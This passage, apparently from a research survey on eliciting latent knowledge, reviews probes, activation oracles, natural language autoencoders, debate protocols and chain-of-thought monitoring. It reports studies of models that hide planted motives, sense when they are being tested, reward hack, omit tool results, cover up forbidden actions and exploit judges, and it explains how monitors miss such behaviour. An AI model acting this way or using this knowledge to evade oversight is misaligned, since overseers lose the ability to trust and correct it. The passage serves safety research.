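Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is not the only feature with a low loss. Let h(q) be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q, and suppose the probe outputs

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

Both terms of the loss are then zero, whatever the rule is. For example, h(q) could be 1 if the question contains a number and 0 otherwise. The probe would answer "no" to "Are cats mammals?" and "yes" to "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", and still have zero loss. Levinstein and Herrmann's example of a probe that finds what is "true and commonly believed" is a special case of this.

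Their second theorem shows that any probe can be converted into one that gives any other set of answers to the questions and has exactly the same loss, provided the loss treats high and low probabilities alike. The conversion replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the original probe disagrees with the other answers. The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that they can be simple.

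Experiments showed that training often does find them. The task was to tell whether a movie review was positive, and the researchers randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes instead learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, depending on their random starting values.

A more natural version described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. With a model trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat her opinion emphatically to get a similarly clear result. In a subtler test, the prompt explained Alice's general position without giving her opinion of each example. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on examples about companies, though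 CCS did relatively well on other topics.

A probe that reports Alice's opinion is a human simulator on a small scale. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future methods will also have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know. CCS subtracts the averages, which removes the most prominent difference between the two texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the probe's failure to CCS's assumption that the next most prominent difference is truth.

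That assumption may often be correct, which would explain why CCS worked in the original tests. A standard statistical method that finds only the direction in which the pairs differ most was about 97% to 98% as effective, so the consistency requirement, which was supposed to single out truth, seems to have contributed little.

### Probes for deception

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by training a probe on labeled examples of the behavior they want to detect. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents that use tools, tested probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. The researchers had the model GLM-4.7-Flash process transcripts of tasks that Google's Gemini had carried out, and applied the probes to GLM's internal activity.

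The falsification probe had a near-perfect AUROC of 0.979. But at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. AUROC can be high even when a probe misses many cases at low false-alarm rates, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that produce too many false alarms to be useful.

These probes also measure GLM's internal response to Gemini's words, not Gemini's own internals. They can detect deception that shows in a transcript, but they would miss a fact that Gemini had worked out without leaving a trace there. To find that kind of latent knowledge, an overseer has to examine the internals of the model that has it.

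Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports more encouraging results in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). It found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it in real time. Reward hacking may be easier to detect than a hidden belief, because researchers can often check separately whether a program does what it should.

### False alarms when lies are rare

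Even an excellent detector can be wrong in nearly all its alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest answers, and one answer in 10,000 is a lie. Among a million answers there are 100 lies, of which it catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest answers. The chance that a flagged answer is a lie is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

so more than 99% of the alarms are false. If one answer in 100 were a lie, the same detector would be right in about 49% of its alarms.

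For half of its alarms to be real when one answer in 10,000 is a lie, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,500. A second, equally accurate detector could also help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. It would flag about 90 of the 95 lies but only 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so about 47% of the answers both detectors flagged would be lies. But two probes that read the same model may well make the same mistakes.

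A monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer task. If it has a 1% chance of flagging each honest turn and the turns are independent, it has about a 39% chance of flagging at least one turn in an entirely honest 50-turn task (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39).

How much this matters depends on the consequences of an alarm. The vault's owners could reject every flagged plan and lose only 1% of the honest plans. They would have to worry about the 5% of lies that the detector misses, because a search for highly rated plans may find them. A company that has to investigate each alarm, or accuse a model of lying, would care much more about false alarms.

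### Deciding which examples are lies

A developer who wants to confirm that a detector's false-alarm rate is one in 10,500 needs many thousands of answers that are certainly honest. If one in 1,000 of these "honest" answers were really a lie, a perfect detector would flag those lies and seem to have a false-alarm rate about 10 times the target.

Evaluating a detector for strategic deception requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples. They found several obstacles to collecting them and consider the proposed workarounds valuable but insufficient by themselves.

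A model's false statement is hard to label as a lie because the model may be mistaken, playing a role, or following an instruction it misunderstood. To label the statement, someone has to know what the model believed and why it answered as it did, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a borderline case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's result, although it was instructed to report results accurately.

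When the researchers translated the model's internal activity into text, they found references to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. They concluded that the model had computed 491 in advance and registered the discrepancy, but had not planned to deceive anyone. A second method, which traces how internal features affect the output, also showed that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. Someone collecting examples of lies would still have to decide whether to include this one.

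### Turning activity into sentences

A probe can usually test for only one thing, and its output is a number. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's internal activity. The training examples come from conversations in which an instruction determines something about the assistant's behavior, such as that it will talk about quantum mechanics, so the researchers know the right answers.

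In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) call such question-answering models activation oracles. In one demonstration, they trained a model to play Taboo by helping the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed both the model's goal and the secret word. Even narrowly trained oracles could generalize well to very different tasks, and adding other kinds of training data improved them further.

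But an oracle could give the right answer without finding any hidden knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activity and answers from that text alone. For instance, if the Taboo model had already given a few hints, an oracle might reconstruct the hints and guess "tree" from them, as a person would.

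An oracle that works this way is another human simulator. If it were attached to the vault's predictor, it could reconstruct the video of a safe diamond and report that the diamond is safe. The researchers partly addressed the weaknesses of oracles by using better conversations, reading activity from several layers and positions, and training on text the model had written.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found other problems when they trained their own oracles. Rewording a question could change a score by about 10%. The oracles also confidently made things up. When the researchers asked one about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it invented a reason involving memorable brand names. An oracle can base a guess on the question itself.

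Their main method, the natural language autoencoder, needs no questions. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns a piece of internal activity, h, into a text, z. The reconstructor then tries to recover h from z alone. If ĥ(z) is the reconstruction, the verbalizer's reward is essentially

r = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

so it earns more when the reconstruction is closer to the original. Nobody has to know beforehand what the activity means.

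In the finished tools, the reconstruction accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity, up from 30% to 40% at the start of this training. The missing part could still matter a great deal, because the reward depends on how much a fact contributes to the activity, and a fact vital to overseers might contribute very little.

### How the text could mislead

A verbalizer's reward depends only on what the reconstructor can recover, so the verbalizer could hide information in its choice of words, as the reporter does in ARC's counterexample to many contest entries.

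Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But in some early experiments, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers prevented this by first training the verbalizer to write summaries. They think enough further training would probably produce a code anyway.

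The summaries could cause a different problem. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them after the researchers asked it to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage, so the verbalizer first learns to write plausible accounts of a model's thoughts. Later training rewards it for better reconstructions, but may penalize it only slightly for a false sentence that sounds right.

Some of the verbalizer's claims are easy to check because they concern the text the model was reading. For example, the verbalizer might write that a passage on Korean history names a particular source when it doesn't. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighboring words were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to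 show whether an individual claim was true. The verbalizer made false claims at about the same rate throughout training.

Researchers can test a claim about a model's beliefs by changing the claim and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. Rereading the passage isn't enough to check it. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that text, along with related words, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

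In a more convincing test, they asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions included code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and altered the model's activity to match, it gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to its activity. The edit included no instruction to choose an odd number, so the text had apparently described a belief that influenced the model's choice.

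The tool can also lead researchers to evidence in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in its original language.

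### Whether a model knows it is being tested

A model might be honest only on tests, so overseers would like to know when it believes it is being tested, even if it doesn't say so. Researchers can't observe that belief directly, but they can change how likely the model is to have it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used three such changes. They compared tests with real use, shifted the model's internal activity toward or away from the idea of a test, and rewrote test questions to make them more realistic. The verbalizer's texts generally changed as expected, though the effect of the rewriting was sometimes too small to be sure of. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs that the model suspected a test. On seven of those 10, the model never put that suspicion into words.

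Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tool found signs of suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in 16% of cases in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training.

These rates are more useful for comparing tests than for estimating what a model believes in any one case. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the tool found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed. The researchers read activity at only 50 points in each response, but the tool often found no suspicion even at points right next to an open statement of it.

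### Searching for a planted motive

In an auditing game, researchers know a model's motives in advance, so they can check whether an auditor identifies them correctly. In one game, they trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a made-up Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. An auditor wins by discovering that the model knows it is exploiting errors in how reward models grade.

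An AI auditor that could use a natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. With other tools it won less than 3% of the time, according to Anthropic. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the model's internal activity and found text linking the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

This is one of the closest experiments to ELK in spirit, because the model knew its motive and had learned to hide it. But at least 85% of these audits failed. The choice of layer also made a large difference. A tool that read activity from just before the model's midpoint could find the motive, but one trained on a later layer identified only particular preferences. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had located the relevant feature there, and overseers of a new model might not know which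 layer to use.

It is also unclear how much of the verbalizer's text came from the activity it read. The verbalizer started as a copy of the deceptive model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented Oxford paper. The researchers interpret their result as eliciting the model's latent knowledge, and an auditor might not care which copy supplied the knowledge. But a verbalizer that draws on its own memory could also attribute to the model thoughts that were not in the activity.

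Internal tools don't always do better than simpler methods. When researchers gave the auditor the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the Oxford paper almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the autoencoder didn't help. Cywiński and colleagues also tried reading the internals of their secret-keeping models, but in all three families they studied, writing the start of the model's reply worked better. That method works when a model has learned to deny something it can still be led to say, but it wouldn't help with a fact the model never puts into words.

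### Anthropic's change of plan

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts produce behavior. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced a shift toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its activity into text was turning out to be practical.

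Lindsey also gave reasons why this work is urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Overseers may therefore lose some of the easiest evidence of what a model is thinking. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking at the time.

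Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. In May, the company had called its autoencoders impractical for large-scale monitoring during training because they generate hundreds of tokens, or pieces of words, for every piece of activity they process. Lindsey says the new tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They can still help investigators decide where to look, as they did when researchers found the faulty translations.

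Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar choice a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it described shifting from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks toward problems where it could measure progress.

This change makes ARC's question more relevant. If people completely understood a network's mechanisms, they could check how it reached a conclusion. But a verbalizer is itself a trained reporter, so its developers have to ask whether training produced something like a direct translator or a model that only writes plausible text.

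Simpler tools leave less room for invented readings. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers. It combines many measurements of how small changes in activity affect later computation, discards the noisy ones, and produces a linear map for each layer. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. But it reads out separate concepts, so an overseer would still have to work out what they imply about the diamond.

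Some researchers think the older aim is still achievable. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues in the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. In an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. He believes people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

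If he is right, researchers could check a verbalizer's claims against the neurons without trusting a second trained network. But his evidence comes from existing models, and a neuron is easy to interpret when it responds to something people recognize. Neurons may be harder to interpret in a model that predicts the world with concepts no person has.

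## Whether the problem can be avoided instead of solved

Optimists who want to avoid ELK are counting on people to be able to check all the work they rely on, which would reduce developers' need to read a network's internals. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes the hope that people can trace any AI answer they rely on back to something a human fully understood. The AI would help them find the answer, but they would rarely have to trust it without checking.

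### Debate and recursive reward modeling

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question while a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

For example, one agent, the author, writes a large change to a program, and the other, the critic, looks for bugs. The critic says a function returns the wrong value. The author traces through the function, and the critic objects to one step, which calls a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version number.

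Irving and colleagues used an analogy with the theory of computation to show that perfect debaters could let a judge with limited time settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debaters, the judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

Recursive reward modeling, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) introduced, uses a chain of assistants:

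1. People train an agent, A₁, by rating its work on a task simple enough for them to judge.
2. A₁ helps them judge the work of a second agent, A₂, on a harder task.
3. A₂ helps them judge A₃, and so on.

To train an agent that writes research papers, people might first train other agents to check whether the experiments were done properly and whether the text reports them accurately. The method assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. It also requires these helpers to cover everything that matters, because the main agent may do anything on an aspect that nobody assesses. The paper leaves open whether errors build up along the chain. If each agent had an independent 2% chance of passing on a serious flaw, a chain of ten would have about an 18% chance of passing on at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

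In the vault example, one agent could defend a plan and another could attack it. If the plan puts a screen in front of the camera, the critic could point to the command that raises the screen, and the owners could check it. They would reject any plan whose defender couldn't answer such objections. The critic would have a reason to volunteer the predictor's knowledge, so nobody would have to extract it.

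### Knowledge that does not come as an argument

This works only if the critic can support what it knows with steps a person can check. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) distinguishes between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by generalizing over data. Debate is designed for the first. A predictor trained on millions of videos might recognize a forged image from a faint pattern in the pixels but be unable to give an argument for its conclusion, much as an experienced doctor may recognize a disease before she can say why.

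Human experts have this trouble too. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could justify to a layperson at that confidence in a reasonable time. An expert's reasoning is short because it relies on concepts she may trust from long experience, and an argument without those concepts can be enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI, whose computation may be short for the AI but hopelessly long when written out in steps that people can judge.

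One researcher had been interested in factored cognition, the general approach of dividing a thinking task into small pieces. After reading ARC's report, they concluded that ELK is essentially a way for such approaches, and maybe factored cognition in general, to fail. This agrees with Christiano and colleagues, whose counterexample about the resources human understanding requires applies even if debate and recursive reward modeling work perfectly.

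### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They fixed several problems, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but could not fix what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew contained an error, but neither could find it.

They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. The honest debater says it is the product of smaller numbers, and offers a quick test that shows this along with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater denies it with two claims:

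- No prime factor is smaller than X.
- No prime factor is larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but anyone who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can split each claim again, and almost every piece the judge examines will be true, just as every piece of an honest argument would be. A judge who can check only a few pieces can't tell the two arguments apart.

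A judge might reject this trick, because testing whether a number is prime is known to be much easier than factoring it, but the physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports her answer, and repeats. She doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. After enough rounds, she has either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

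Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only if the argument is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. They believed many important decisions have no such argument. Developers would then have to find either a class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws or a way to trust what a model has learned from data. The second option is very close to ELK, which ARC posed a year later.

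### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate that the honest side can win without locating the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks one whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

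Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his error falls to about 0.01. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, and she gets it only if she says which way he is wrong. She therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find.

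The main theorem compares Alice's average rewards. If d is the number of levels in the debate and ρ measures how fragile her argument is, an honest Alice with a good argument can expect at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most

Pr(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by using more computation. An Alice who answers wrongly half the time therefore gets at most about half of what an honest one can get.

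The guarantee for an honest Alice requires that she can correctly answer every subquestion in her own argument and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of studies support a drug, a few bad studies won't change the majority, and ρ is 4. A mathematical proof is far more fragile, because one false step can ruin it.

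The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to err in this direction, so the owners of a vault would lose some good plans but would not, on average, reward bad ones. Three of the researchers found an error in the main theorem of the paper's 2025 version and fixed it for the July 2026 version.

It is also uncertain whether training would produce the Bob that the theorem requires. The proof constructs him with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. The bound on his size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

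### A limit on what debate can check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol in which Bob may either pick a subclaim to continue with or show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support her claim, but a majority don't. Then she must have misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from the papers she cited in support, his chance of finding a misdescribed one is at least (1/6) / (2/3), or 1/4. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single misdescribed one would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50.

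The chance of catching a lie after d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 papers or subclaims at each of three levels, the number of debates Bob may need on average looks like this:

| What Alice's claim depends on | ρ | Debates needed to catch a lie |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, and she says 66 of 99 support her | about 4 | about 60 |
| A majority, and she says 50 of 99 support her | 50 | 125,000 |
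| All 99 subclaims being true | 99 | 970,299 |

In the last row, debate is no faster than checking everything. This protocol works on every individual question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only use human judgments, without any information about how people reach them.

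This makes Barnes and Christiano's worry more precise. If the only arguments for a fact are fragile, debate can't establish it efficiently, even if the AI is certain of it. Both protocols also rely on the final human judgments being correct, which they might not be if the last question concerns physics that nobody understands.

### What happens when models debate

Experiments on training with debate are recent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. When the model was trained only to satisfy the judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic mostly prevented this. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With the critic it was 74.7%, so debate closed about 45%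 of that gap.

The gain in peak accuracy is small, but staying near the peak may matter more, because a developer who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training. However, the critic learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. They think critics will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

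*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to weigh its objections as testimony instead of checking them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

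People may be better judges than weak models, but the evidence is modest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Advice from a single AI, which might argue for either side, didn't help. Weighted votes among several people reached 65.3%. AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

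These results support using debate to improve ordinary training. They provide much weaker support for relying on debate instead of ELK, because the arguments in every experiment were about things people already knew how to check.

### Reading what a model writes to itself

Overseers might also learn what a model knows by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and final answers.

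A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. Researchers test this by hiding a hint to a wrong answer near a question. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, that reasoning is unfaithful. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a 2025 study found that models disclosed their use of a hint in well under 20% of cases, and concluded that monitoring can reveal bad behavior but can't rule it out.

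Models may have to write down more of their reasoning when the task is hard. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave 11 models two kinds of hints. Simple hints stated a wrong answer, while complex hints required a calculation to decode. All 11 models followed simple hints without saying so more often than chance would explain, by 3 to 38 percentage points. With complex hints, that rate fell close to chance for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it nearly always said so.

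This is encouraging for plans that take many steps to work out. But models differ in how much they can do without writing out their steps, and that amount may grow. Most of the models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly needed them. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often mentioned a hint when they could have decoded it silently. However, none of the models was told to hide anything, and the habit might disappear if developers trained a model to satisfy a monitor.

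A model's internals may also show what it will do before it writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding that probes applied at that point predicted whether the model would use a hint as accurately as a monitor that read all the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes research in which models kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. In such cases, the written reasoning is a poor record of how the model decided.

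In March 2026 Korbak and Carroll reported for OpenAI that models' ability to control their written reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring yet, but warned that monitoring could get worse for other reasons. By September, OpenAI was calling the decline that Lindsey cited for GPT-6 Astra "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

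Written reasoning, like debate, is therefore most useful for knowledge that a model works out step by step. If a predictor recognizes a forged image without intermediate steps, it has no reasoning to write down.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

Developers might have to avoid ELK only until AI systems they can oversee find a better alignment method. That plan depends on whether people can check the research those systems produce.

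Some of it is easy to check, because a computer can verify a formal proof, whoever wrote it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring such proofs for the mathematical parts of a debate. A proof checker might have caught the error in their first version. But it could not have shown whether real disputes about an AI's plans have stable arguments, which determines how useful their theorem is.

Experiments are harder to check. Li and colleagues describe an AI social science researcher that could calculate hundreds of statistics and report only the most surprising one. An AI that studies alignment could do the same, or tamper with its tests as programming models have done. A second AI could look for these faults, and people could confirm its findings by rerunning the analysis.

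AI systems already do some research of this kind. But in Anthropic's auditing game, people could score the AI auditor only because they had planted the motive it was looking for. With a new model, they could perhaps confirm a motive the auditor found, but would have trouble confirming that there was none.

The same difficulty arises if an AI proposes a solution to ELK. Suppose its method passes every test that has an answer key, and the developers ask the AI whether it knows of any situation in which the method would produce a human simulator. If the AI says no, they have to decide whether to believe an answer they can't check, which is the problem the method was supposed to solve.

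Developers do have one advantage, because people can often understand a counterexample once somebody finds it. They could have one AI propose methods and reward another for finding counterexamples, as in ARC's builder-breaker game. A counterexample would be useful even if it came from an AI they didn't trust. But a failure to find one would reassure them only if the second AI was capable enough and really trying.

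The researcher who connected ELK with factored cognition had hoped to develop tools for alignment research and aligned AI together, but after reading about ELK wanted to be more careful about how and when to build such tools. Christiano and colleagues conclude, more practically, that if AI systems are going to work on alignment, people should do more of that work first, to learn whether it is feasible and to better supervise AIs whose abilities are uneven.

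### What is still necessary

The claim that every safe path requires solving ELK is too strong, at least for systems about as capable as the people and tools that check them. Developers can use systems whose plans depend on stable arguments, reject the others, and accept the loss of their benefits.

It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that developers need something like ELK if they want to act on everything a very capable model knows. Debate can't efficiently establish facts that have only fragile arguments, and a model's written reasoning may not include facts the model recognizes without working them out. A company that refuses to use such knowledge will be at a disadvantage if its competitors use it.

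Whether ELK is necessary in the long run depends on what developers can achieve before that disadvantage becomes too large. If systems they can oversee produce an alignment method that people can verify, developers may never have to solve ELK themselves. But if they must rely on an AI's assurance that the method has no hidden flaw, they will only have postponed the problem.
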